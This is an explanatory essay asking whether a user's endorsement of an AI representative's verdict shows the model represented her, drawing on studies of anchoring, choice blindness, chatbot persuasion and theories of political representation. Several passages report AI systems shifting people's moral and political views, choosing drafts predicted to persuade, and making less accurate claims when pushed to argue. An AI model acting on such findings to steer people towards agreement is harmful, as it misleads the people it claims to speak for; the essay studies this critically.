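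A representative on the site interviews its user and keeps notes in a text file, which it uses in debates. It can join debates on a schedule without asking the user. In a debate, it writes an opinion for the user and ranks the statements proposed by other representatives. Users can edit all of this at any time, and a weekly email shows them the recent action that a language model rates as most likely to have misrepresented them.

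Of 91 users whose representatives had submitted opinions through the site's own system, only eight had ever revised one. This is reassuring only if the opinions were accurate, and there is some reason to doubt that they were. Opinions that representatives wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is", an opening that 36 people would be unlikely to choose independently. Users with longer files did not get more distinctive opinions. None of this proves that the representatives were wrong, because only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic and similar opinions can still be correct.

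The researchers did not ask users for independent ratings, and they used language models to judge how well the final statements represented each participant. So nobody knows how many of the unrevised opinions their users read or would have endorsed.

The few revisions are also ambiguous, because they don't show whether a user was correcting a mistake or had changed their mind, perhaps after reading the debate. The researchers suggest asking users which it was. A correction affects only what the representative does next, so if it has already misstated Mara's view of medical privacy in ten debates, she has to find and fix all ten herself.

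## Can seeing the verdict and its rationale create agreement?

Suppose Mara would have alerted the licensing agency about the driver, but then reads a verdict, made on her behalf, to alert no one. She could move towards the verdict simply because she has seen it, defend it because someone has told her it is her own view, or find the rationale convincing. Researchers have measured each of these effects, though mostly with people who were labelling texts, judging common sense or comparing chatbot responses, and less often with people whose own values were in question.

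### One model, two scores

Anchoring is people's tendency to settle near the first answer they see. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how anchoring affects a language model's score. They hired 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from recorded group conversations, including 200 excerpts about health and vaccine decisions in New York during the pandemic. Workers could give each New York excerpt one or more of 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", or none. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers labelled without help, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels, which they could accept or ignore.

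Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, crowd workers chose 40% of the labels it had suggested. When the page showed the suggestions, workers chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how they were displayed. Workers still accepted suggestions in the version that said they came from an AI.

The researchers also scored GPT-4 by *F1*, a common measure of how well two sets of labels match. It equals twice the number of labels the model and the crowd share, divided by the total number they gave. Suppose GPT-4 gives a label to 20 excerpts and the crowd gives it to 10, with 8 in common. The F1 is 16 divided by 30, or .53. Now suppose the crowd sees GPT-4's suggestions first and gives the label to 18 excerpts, with 16 in common. The F1 rises to 32 divided by 38, or .84, even though GPT-4's labels are the same.

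In the experiment, GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of .47 when scored against the labels of people who worked alone, and .79 against those of people who saw its suggestions. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the scores were .44 and .79. The models and excerpts were the same both times, so the rise came entirely from letting people review the model's labels instead of writing their own. Replacing a prediction test with an endorsement test makes much the same change.

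Some of the rise may not be error, because someone choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion may have reminded them of it. To find out, researchers would need correct labels that depended on neither GPT-4 nor the people who had seen its suggestions, and such labels may not exist for a task this subjective. Either way, the suggestions would give anyone studying why New Yorkers got vaccinated a rather different picture of them. The crowd found people "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts when working alone and in 19 when shown suggestions.

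The workers who saw suggestions also felt more confident and thought they understood the community better, but they did no better on questions that checked their understanding of the task. So Mara's confidence that a verdict represents her may come partly from having seen it.

### Would experts, or people with a stake, do better?

Crowdworkers have little reason to argue with a suggestion. In an earlier study, *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four international policy specialists label interviews about AI policy in India by topic. GPT-4's labels matched the experts' with an average F1 of about .50 when the experts worked alone and .75 when they saw its labels. The experts also worked more than twice as fast with the labels, so they may have been checking less. Four people and four interviews can't settle much, but expertise doesn't seem to have kept them from being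 swayed by the labels.

The same experts had earlier drawn up the list of topics, and two of them had started from a list by GPT-4. Those two mostly merged or deleted its topics and seldom added new ones. GPT-4's list lacked five topics that all four experts later agreed to include, among them policing and surveillance. Mara could similarly overlook what a rationale leaves out.

Anchoring isn't always large. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels for 40 short texts and agreed with it 70% to 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly. Two annotators are very few, and a simple explanation is that they would have agreed with the model anyway. Anchoring can raise agreement most where people would otherwise disagree with the model, and those are the cases where an endorsement test is supposed to be informative.

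Mara is judging for herself, not labelling a stranger's remarks, but experiments with recommender systems, which predict how much a person will like a film or a product, suggest that she could still be swayed. Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* describes one in which people re-rated films next to a "prediction" that the researchers had deliberately skewed. Their ratings were generally consistent, but they tended to move towards the false prediction, sometimes from negative to positive. A false prediction can't have reminded people of their real opinions, so this looks like anchoring, even though they were judging their own tastes.

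Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, point out that the distorted ratings go back into the system as evidence of what the person likes, which can lead to further errors. An AI representative that learned from Mara's endorsements would have the same problem. How a system displays its prediction also matters. According to Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn't just be a numbers game*, people who learned how much "the system" expected them to enjoy a joke were swayed more by a prediction shown as a number than by one shown as a mark on a graphic scale. A verdict such as "alert no one" is at least as definite as a number, though nobody in these studies rated anything as serious as the case of a driver with epilepsy.

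### Defending an answer one never gave

In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg surveyed 160 people in a park on moral questions. About half rated abstract principles, and the rest rated current issues, such as whether the Swedish government should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. Both groups used a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The researchers then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them.

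The survey had changed in the meantime. Its first page carried a lightly glued slip of paper, which stuck to the back of the clipboard when participants folded the page over (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012, *Lifting the Veil of Morality*). This exposed the same statements with two of them reversed. Someone who had strongly agreed that large-scale surveillance of e-mail "ought to be forbidden" now appeared to have strongly agreed that it ought to be permitted.

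Participants noticed just under half of the reversed answers, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Of all participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Three raters who hadn't seen the participants' ratings judged the strength of these arguments from transcripts. The more extreme the reversed answer, the more strongly participants tended to argue for it.

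Hall and Johansson call this *choice blindness*. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment, in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time.

The answers these people failed to correct had moved by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so many had not been near the middle, which suggests that the people who gave them did have opinions. Nearly a third of the reversed answers at the ends of the scale also went uncorrected. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the reversals, but people were more likely to notice if they held a strong view on the particular statement, or if they were politically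 active and the statement was about a current issue.

The experiment gives reason to doubt a common way of checking survey answers. A researcher who worries that Mara is just clicking "yes" might ask her why the verdict represents her, and will probably take her endorsement more seriously if she gives a thoughtful explanation. But Hall and colleagues' participants gave thoughtful explanations too. Her explanation would show that she can find reasons for the view, but not that she held it before the researcher attributed it to her.

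Still, the participants believed they had given the answers themselves. In an ordinary endorsement test, people know the verdict is the model's, and if Mara rated the case ten minutes ago, she may remember what she chose. Choice blindness is a closer match for systems that show people an account of their own opinions. Someone confirming a value card, or finding an opinion that her Habermolt representative wrote weeks ago, may not remember whether she ever said that.

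### What 91% means

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the trick on the kind of annotation that companies use to train chatbots. Fifty annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses, picked the better one, and explained their choice on the next page. Four times per annotator, that page showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." The annotators failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

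Some annotators justified the swapped response in detail. One had picked a response that traced Lucifer's name "the morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a response that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the annotator praised it as specific and accurate. Other justifications were based on the response the annotator had actually chosen, and some were vague enough to fit either.

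Some participants noticed the swaps but said nothing. By Wu's count, 40% showed some awareness of them, and nine who had never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed a technical fault, or not thought it was their job to complain. A study that records only whether people object would count their silence as agreement.

The 91% probably overstates what would happen with Mara. Wu's annotators read unfamiliar text on subjects they may not have cared about, and they couldn't see the two responses side by side when they wrote their justifications. Their choices also matched the existing labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time, and chance alone would give 50%, so many of the preferences Wu swapped can't have been strong. Hall and colleagues' result, in which people let slightly more than half of the reversals pass, is a better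 guide to moral opinions.

Asking Mara later what she really thinks may not undo the effect, because by explaining why the verdict is hers she may have come to partly agree with it. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people can come to like the swapped option more, at least in the seconds after accepting it. Wu cites an earlier experiment in which secretly reversing people's political answers changed how they intended to vote.

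### Arguing for and against the same answer

In the experiments described so far, people had to come up with any reasons themselves. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested how much being given reasons matters by having GPT-4o argue both for and against the same answers.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions from two tests of common sense, one about social situations and one about everyday knowledge. In one question from the second test, a person without a car wants to listen to talk radio in private, and one possible answer is "bedroom". GPT-4o's rationale for this answer was that a bedroom is private and quiet, and its rationale against was that many people share one. For each of 100 questions, the researchers took the correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, and collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible)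 to 5 (very likely). Raters saw a rationale in favour, a rationale against, or both. For comparison, the researchers used ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no rationale.

The table gives the average ratings. The gap is the difference between the correct answers and the wrong ones.

| Rationale shown | Social: correct | Social: wrong | Gap | Everyday: correct | Everyday: wrong | Gap |
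|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| In favour | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

A rationale in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by a little under half a point, and a rationale against lowered the ratings of both correct and wrong answers. Surprisingly, rationales in favour also lowered the ratings of correct answers, by 0.26 points on the social questions and 0.44 on the others. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, people take this to mean that it is only plausible. The earlier raters may also have used the scale a little differently. That wouldn't affect the comparison between rationales for and against, where the average ratings of the same answers differed by 0.6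 to 1.1 points.

An endorsement test relies on people telling verdicts that fit them from verdicts that don't, so the gap between correct and wrong answers matters more than the averages. That gap shrank by more than 40% when people read a rationale in favour of the answer, which an endorsement test normally shows. They could still tell correct answers from wrong ones, but less clearly than without a rationale.

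Showing both rationales only partly solved the problem. Ratings of the wrong answers returned to roughly their original level, but ratings of the correct ones stayed well below theirs, because the argument against an obvious answer lowered its rating more than the argument for it could raise it. On the social questions, the gap was no wider with both rationales than with only the favourable one. A balanced presentation is therefore not neutral. After reading a competent case against a verdict, Mara might doubt it even if she would otherwise have accepted it immediately.

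These questions were about what is likely, and people don't care whether someone listens to the radio in a bedroom. Mara might give up a guess about bedrooms much more readily than a conviction about privacy. On the other hand, both kinds of rationale work by drawing attention to possibilities, such as a shared bedroom or a seizure that never comes. Most people share a fairly firm sense of what bedrooms are like, but Mara has nothing as firm to rely on when she weighs the driver's privacy against the safety of strangers.

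### Moral verdicts, with and without reasons

If rationales are the problem, a researcher could leave them out. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this idea in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. Participants considered whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram that would otherwise kill five people. Before answering, each read a short piece of advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. The advice came with or without an argument, and the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral advisor.

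The table gives the percentage of the 1,269 participants who then thought it right to push the stranger.

| | Advice in favour | Advice against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, verdict only | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, but adding reasons had no detectable effect. Krügel and colleagues think that people find such dilemmas unpleasant, accept any advice to relieve the discomfort, and then justify the choice to themselves. Consistent with this, people who had followed the advice rated it as more plausible when it came from ChatGPT than when the same advice came from a moral advisor, even though they gave ChatGPT less moral authority.

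The study had no group that judged the case without advice. Most people in other surveys think it wrong to push the stranger, so the advice in favour of pushing probably accounts for most of the effect. The researchers also analysed only participants who could recall who had advised them and what the advice was, which may have made the effect look larger by leaving out people who paid little attention. The advice dates from ChatGPT's first weeks in 2022, but the result doesn't depend on the model's ability, since the verdict alone swayed participants as much as the verdict with an argument. Removing the rationale from an endorsement test would stop its arguments from persuading Mara, but she could still rely on the verdict.

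Other experiments recorded people's judgments first, so they can show who changed their minds. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged the same bridge dilemma and a milder version, in which diverting the vehicle kills one person but saves five. They then read a model's argument against their judgment. About 37% reversed their judgment of the bridge case, and 32% reversed their judgment of the milder one. The study didn't test human arguments, so those might have changed just as many minds.

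Longer conversations moved people in whichever direction the researchers had chosen. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 dilemmas alone and, a week later, discuss them with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Those who talked to the rule-based model became more inclined to follow rules, and the others became more inclined to weigh consequences. The two groups ended up about 0.9 standard deviations apart on each inclination, and were still 0.5 to 0.7 apart when they judged the dilemmas alone again two weeks later.

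In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided the topic of morality. Ratings fell by about half a point on a nine-point scale when the first chatbot argued for leniency, and rose by about 1.25 points when it argued for strictness. Two weeks later, the changes were at least as large.

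The persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but the researchers report analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation. Participants rated the two chatbots as equally convincing, so a researcher can't rely on asking Mara whether the rationale persuaded her. She may honestly say no even if it did, as in the Habermas Machine study, where people preferred the group's statement to their own while reporting no change of view.

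### How much persuasion, and for how long?

The largest experiments concern politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models. The model was instructed to change the participant's mind about one of 707 issues. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed with a position on the issue, from 0 to 100.

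Some participants instead read a single 200-word message, which is more like a rationale than a debate is. GPT-4o was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive in conversation than in a message, so the message alone must have moved people by about 7 points. That is enough to matter when opinion is almost evenly split, but far smaller than the effect of the advice about the bridge.

Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. This is mildly reassuring, because a rationale written for Mara will usually mention what she has said about herself. But the models in the experiment used what they knew about people to argue against their views. A rationale that begins with Mara's own sentence about privacy presents the verdict as something she has already committed to, which may make it harder to resist.

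Selecting among drafts made a larger difference. The researchers trained a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most and used it to choose from at least 12 drafts. For two open models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and made their claims slightly less accurate. A system that picks the rationale it predicts people will like best could have much the same effect, even if its designers only wanted people to feel well represented.

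The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, but it also lowered accuracy. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that people are poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with people's sense that it had lied or made things up (0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Mara would probably endorse the verdict just as readily if the rationale's claim about how patients would react to reporting were false.

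In the 2026 experiments, newer models were more persuasive than every group of people tested, including world-champion debaters. Much of the advantage seems to have come from writing more. The models wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers restricted a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A rationale of two or three sentences should therefore be considerably less persuasive than the results without those limits imply.

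Much of the effect also wears off. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, people who had talked to a model had moved by 12.9 points immediately afterwards, but by only 1.9 points when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later. In an endorsement test, people usually answer within minutes of reading the rationale, when the effect is strongest.

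Sceptics of this research say it exaggerates the danger because hardly anyone debates politics with a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides good evidence for that. The study gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open attempt at persuasion, in a survey that told people what to discuss, moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

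The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. Forty per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never had a conversation in which it did, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page to encourage such conversations. When the researchers instead paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that quietly favoured social media, opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations.

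For most purposes this is a reason to discount laboratory results. But an endorsement test resembles a laboratory study more than most other settings where a model might change someone's mind, because people are paid to read about one question and then asked what they think.

### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) also found evidence on the other side in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answer to each. They picked the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. One group of 20 saw only the answers. The other groups also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations, explanations by human experts, or the probability the model gave to each option.

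| | Agreed with the model when it was right | Corrected the model when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the explanations followed the model more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong. If the explanations had merely been persuasive, people would have followed it more often in both cases. This group was also the only one to beat the model's 60% accuracy. Each group had only twenty people, but the difference in accuracy is large.

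The benefit didn't extend to visual puzzles, where people had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. The group that saw the model's explanations corrected only 16% of the model's mistakes, the lowest figure of any group that saw its answers, though the differences could be due to chance. In another experiment with the same puzzles, adding an explanation made people more confident but no more accurate. Even on the logic questions, people who saw the best explanations corrected fewer than half of the mistakes.

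One likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the explanation. If ChatGPT-5 relies on a premise that isn't in the passage, a careful reader can notice that. A verbal explanation of a visual pattern is harder to check against the pattern. Readers often couldn't check the rationales in Palta and colleagues' experiment at all, because the questions left out the relevant facts. For example, a question about listening to the radio gave no information about who shares the bedroom.

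Mara's case has something in common with both. No passage contains the right answer about the driver, and she can't easily check how patients behave. But she can compare the rationale with what she cares about at least as well as anyone else can. The verdict "alert no one" gives her little to go on by itself, but if the rationale opens by saying that a seizure is not certain, she can see that the model has assumed she is relaxed about risk, and say that it is wrong about her.

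That would work best when the model has misread a value she already holds clearly. But her sentence about privacy doesn't settle the driver's case, so she could check a rationale for either verdict against her values, find no mistake, and endorse whichever verdict she read.

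## Does a verdict represent someone who was persuaded by it?

Suppose Mara chose to alert the licensing agency, but after reading the model's verdict and rationale, she agrees that the chatbot should alert no one. A friend could have changed her mind in the same way. The new opinion would still be hers, but we wouldn't say the friend had been representing her before they talked.

Political theorists have standards for representatives that closely resemble the two tests. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the usual starting point, distinguishes several senses of the word, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* gives the standard for each. The standard for *descriptive* representation is how accurately the representative resembles the people represented, as a good survey sample resembles a population. For *symbolic* representation, it is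 how far those people accept the representative, as citizens accept a flag or a monarch. Pitkin thought that people often disagree about representatives because they apply the standard for one sense to another.

The prediction test measures resemblance, and the endorsement test measures acceptance. But a model that decides in Mara's name what a chatbot should do about a driver is *acting for* her, which neither a flag nor a sample does for anyone. We therefore need an argument to show that either test sets the right standard.

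### The case for asking her afterwards

The argument for endorsement goes like this:

1. Mara has the last word on what represents her.
2. Her first rating may be too hasty to show what she really thinks.
3. A verdict with reasons lets her judge the case again with more in view.
4. Her answer after reading them is therefore the better standard.

Pitkin's work gives the first premise some support. She wrote that representatives should promote the interests of the people they act for, in ways those people don't object to. It would be strange for a researcher to insist that a verdict represents Mara because it matches a box she ticked, when she has just said that it doesn't represent her.

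Mara's "yes" is less decisive than her "no", though. A politician who talked every constituent out of objecting would technically meet Pitkin's condition. Fossen (2019), in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, reads Pitkin as caring less about whether people object than about whether the representative stays open to objections. On his reading, neither the representative nor the person represented has the last word on what that person's interests are. Even if Mara has the last word on what she thinks now, she could be wrong about whether the model knew what she thought last week.

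The philosopher John Rawls gave a reason to accept the second premise. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he relied on *considered judgments*, which people make when they are in a good position to judge. He set aside judgments people make hesitantly, when they are frightened, or when they stand to gain. Mara had nothing to gain, but she had never thought about epileptic drivers and may have spent only a minute on the question. Rawls also expected considered judgments to change. In the method he called *reflective equilibrium*, a person compares her judgments of cases with her general principles and revises whichever she is less sure of until they fit. Mara had written a principle about privacy and then rated a case. Nobody had asked her whether the two fitted together, but the rationale gave her a reason to check.

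Opinion researchers have tried something similar with the *deliberative poll*. An ordinary poll collects quick answers, but a deliberative poll questions people before and after they have learned about an issue and discussed it. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, distinguish two criteria that such methods might aim to meet. Under the *mirror criterion*, people should be able to recognise themselves in an account of what they want. Under the *reflective criterion*, they should have weighed their aims against each other and against other people's. An endorsement test can easily meet the first criterion without the second, because people can recognise themselves in a well-written paragraph with very little reflection.

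The third premise is the weakest. Mara has more to consider after reading the rationale, but the model chose what to add. Rawls had in mind someone who considers rival principles and the arguments for them, and people in a deliberative poll hear from competing sides. Mara has read only one rationale, written by the model whose verdict she is judging.

A defender of endorsement could reply that nobody reflects on everything, and that Mara's first rating also depended on what happened to come to mind, perhaps a crash she had seen on the news. That seems right, and is a good reason not to treat her first rating as beyond question. But it supports giving her a longer and more balanced process, which endorsement tests usually don't provide.

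### The case for asking her first

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. A representative should carry a person's view, not supply it.
2. If the representative produced the person's agreement, that agreement is no evidence that it carried her view.
3. The researcher must therefore fix the standard before she sees the verdict.

Pitkin again seems to support the first premise, since she wrote that the representative must be responsive to the represented "rather than the other way around". But anyone who thinks of representatives as trustees will reject it. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament, that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment".

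A model acting as a person's trustee may make judgments that have little to do with that person. Fulay and colleagues tested this with 100 invented American voters whose biographies GPT-4o wrote. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how the policy would affect the voter in the short and long term, and voted for the better outcome. When long-term effects counted for more, the trustees' votes generally moved towards expert opinion on questions where experts agree, such as whether genetically modified food is safe. On questions where experts disagree, the votes tended to move towards the position the model took when it wasn't given a voter.

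The table shows the share of voters on whose behalf each model supported a policy.

| Policy | Model | As delegate | As trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| More immigration | GPT-4o | 66% | 98% |
| Universal health care | GPT-4o | 65% | 100% |
| Higher tariffs | Claude Sonnet | 63% | 99% |
| Higher tariffs | GPT-4o mini | 64% | 3% |

Fulay and colleagues count free trade among the questions on which experts agree, yet one trustee concluded that nearly all of the 100 voters would be better off with higher tariffs, and another concluded that hardly any of the same voters would. The models are old and the voters were not real, so the exact figures don't matter much. But when a trustee gives Mara a verdict "in her long-term interest", the verdict may reflect which model the company bought rather than her interest.

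A deeper objection to the first premise is that the person may not already have a view for the verdict to represent. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets of about equal value, one with a high chance of winning a little and the other with a low chance of winning a lot. Many people chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had been reporting a preference they already had, their ranking of the bets shouldn't have depended on how the researchers asked. This work helped establish that people often construct their preferences as they answer.

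Mara might do the same. If asked which response is best, she may picture a crash and choose the alert. If asked how serious a breach of privacy would have to be before a chatbot company should apologise for it, she may picture the patient and decide that an alert is unforgivable. Fixing her standard early keeps the model from influencing it, but the question she is asked still can.

Some political theorists, known as constructivists, make a similar claim about voters. They hold that representatives partly create the preferences they are supposed to represent, so those preferences can't serve as an independent standard for judging the representatives. Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, therefore proposes a different standard, *reflexivity*, which is roughly how far a political system encourages objections and takes them into account. Fossen illustrates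 how a representation can change what it represents with a self-conscious king who sees a majestic portrait of himself, gains confidence, and becomes majestic. The portrait ends up accurate, but only because the king saw it. A rationale might change Mara's view in the same way, and a researcher who tested her only afterwards would find that she agreed with the verdict without learning that the rationale had persuaded her.

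Fossen thinks Pitkin can accept all this. He takes her remark about "the other way around" to be about justification, not influence. Representatives may influence what people want, but they must be able to justify their actions by those people's interests. The people owe them no such justification in return. On this reading, the model is allowed to change Mara's mind, but the agreement it produces can't justify leaving the driver alone. The justification has to be that the verdict serves what matters to her.

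This preserves most of the first premise, but it requires distinguishing what matters to Mara from the answer she gave first. Her first rating is good evidence of what she values, and the model didn't influence it, but it could still be wrong.

The second premise is too strong. Even if a rationale persuaded someone to endorse a verdict, their endorsement can be evidence that the verdict fits their values, provided that the rationale seldom persuades people whose values the verdict doesn't fit. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the verdict fits Mara's values, and that 90% of people whose values it fits will endorse it after reading the rationale. If only 30% of the people it doesn't fit would also endorse it, her endorsement raises the chance of a fit to 75%. If 80% of them would, the chance rises to just 53%. So how strongly her endorsement supports a fit depends almost entirely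 on how often people in her position endorse a verdict that doesn't fit their values.

### Learning or manipulation?

Both arguments are compatible with Mara learning something from a rationale. Most people would say she had learned about her own values if it reminded her how much she cares about patients being frank, but that she had been manipulated if it wore her down or misled her. It is surprisingly hard to explain what distinguishes the two cases.

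If the rationale says that most patients stop mentioning seizures once they expect a report, and that is false, then Mara's agreement rests on a mistake. It would be better to ask whether she would still endorse the verdict after someone corrected the errors than to require that every reason be true. That requirement is too strict, because a rationale can contain an error that makes no difference. For example, it might exaggerate how many patients would keep quiet, but Mara would agree even with the correct figure. The requirement also allows true statements that mislead. "On most days he will drive without having a seizure" may be accurate, but it makes the risk sound smaller than it is.

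A second possible condition is that Mara has heard the other side. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes *narrative accountability*, in which representatives explain their decisions, from *deliberative accountability*, in which representatives and constituents question and answer each other. In an endorsement test, Mara usually gets an explanation but can't ask questions. In a conversation, she could ask why the chatbot shouldn't give the man a week to stop driving and then report him. However, the model would also be answering for the other side, and it might do that badly. People can also change their minds honestly without hearing both sides. If Mara read a letter from a woman who had hidden her epilepsy for years for fear of losing her licence, it might change her view for good, and nobody would call the letter manipulative for leaving out the case for reporting.

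Perhaps the test should be whether an equally good case for the opposite verdict would have persuaded Mara. If she would have endorsed "alert the agency" just as readily after reading an equally fluent rationale for it, her endorsement reflects which rationale she was given. This seems to be the most useful of the conditions for judging whether a verdict represents her, but failing it doesn't prove that anyone manipulated her. Her values may leave the question open, in which case she could sincerely accept either verdict, and neither would represent her better than the other.

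The condition can also be too strict. Someone who accepts a sound proof might have fallen for a clever fallacy on the other side, but the proof still gave her a good reason to believe its conclusion. And if one side really has better reasons, a model can't write an equally good case for the other, only one that sounds equally good.

Whether a change in Mara's view lasts doesn't settle whether it was genuine, even though time lets her forget the wording and notice any doubts. In the experiments that used chatbots to shift people's moral judgments, much or all of the change remained two weeks later, and the people had not known that anyone was trying to persuade them. The effects of successful propaganda also last. Likewise, if Mara learned something real from the rationale and changed her mind again a month later because her brother had a seizure, the second change wouldn't mean that the first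 was manipulation.

### Would she mind how it happened?

Philosophers have faced much the same problem in defining *autonomy*, which is, roughly, governing oneself by one's own values. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) describes an influential approach that requires people to endorse their own desires on reflection. Harry Frankfurt, its best-known proponent, held that a person acts freely when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. This is close to an endorsement test that a person runs on herself. A familiar objection is that whatever manipulated her desires may have manipulated her reflection too. If a further round of reflection has to check the first, that round will need checking too, and so on without end.

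John Christman answered in 1991 by looking at the history of a desire. Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* quotes his main condition: the person did not resist the way the desire developed, or would not have resisted it if she had paid attention. Christman also required that nothing was interfering with her ability to reflect at the time and that she was not deceiving herself.

A researcher could apply this to Mara by telling her how the rationale was written. Suppose the system wrote 16 drafts, predicted which one she would like best and showed her that one, and would have done the same for the opposite verdict. If Mara withdraws her agreement when she learns this, her agreement depended on her not knowing it, and it would be hard to keep claiming that the verdict represents her. If she says that she has reconsidered the reasons and still accepts them, she has a much better claim to the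 view as her own.

Someone who has been manipulated can still meet the condition. An effective rationale might leave Mara so pleased with her new opinion that she also approves of the method, and says she is glad the system found the version that persuaded her. Christman's additional requirements are meant to exclude such cases, but they bring back the question of what counts as interference. Her reaction would probably also depend on how the process was described to her, since "the system picked the clearest of several drafts" and "the system picked the draft most likely to make you say yes" could both be true of it.

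It can also be too strict, because people often dislike how they got something they are glad to have. An adult who loves playing the piano may be appalled at how her teacher made her practise. Mara could be furious about the 16 drafts, check the argument with a friend who has epilepsy, and decide that it was right. According to the review of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christman's later work asks instead whether sustained reflection would leave a person *alienated* from the way she lives. That suits Mara's case better, because she can resent the method without feeling that the opinion belongs to someone else.

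Christman's condition tests whether the opinion is now Mara's own, while the equally good opposite case tests whether her agreement is any evidence that the model understood her, so they don't conflict. A good rationale could pass the first test and fail the second if it fairly persuaded her of something she had no previous leaning towards. The verdict would then represent her only from the moment she accepted it. A company that wants to know whether its model can judge the next case without asking her needs to know whether the verdict represented her before she was persuaded.

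### Who gave the model the job?

Even a model that passed both tests would not have Mara's permission to speak for her.

Theories of representation distinguish *authorisation*, the process by which a representative gets the position, from how well the representative then performs. They usually pair authorisation with *accountability*, which includes people's power to punish or replace a representative who ignores them. Burke claimed the right to vote against Bristol's wishes, but Bristol had elected him, and he gave up the seat in 1780 when he was clearly going to lose.

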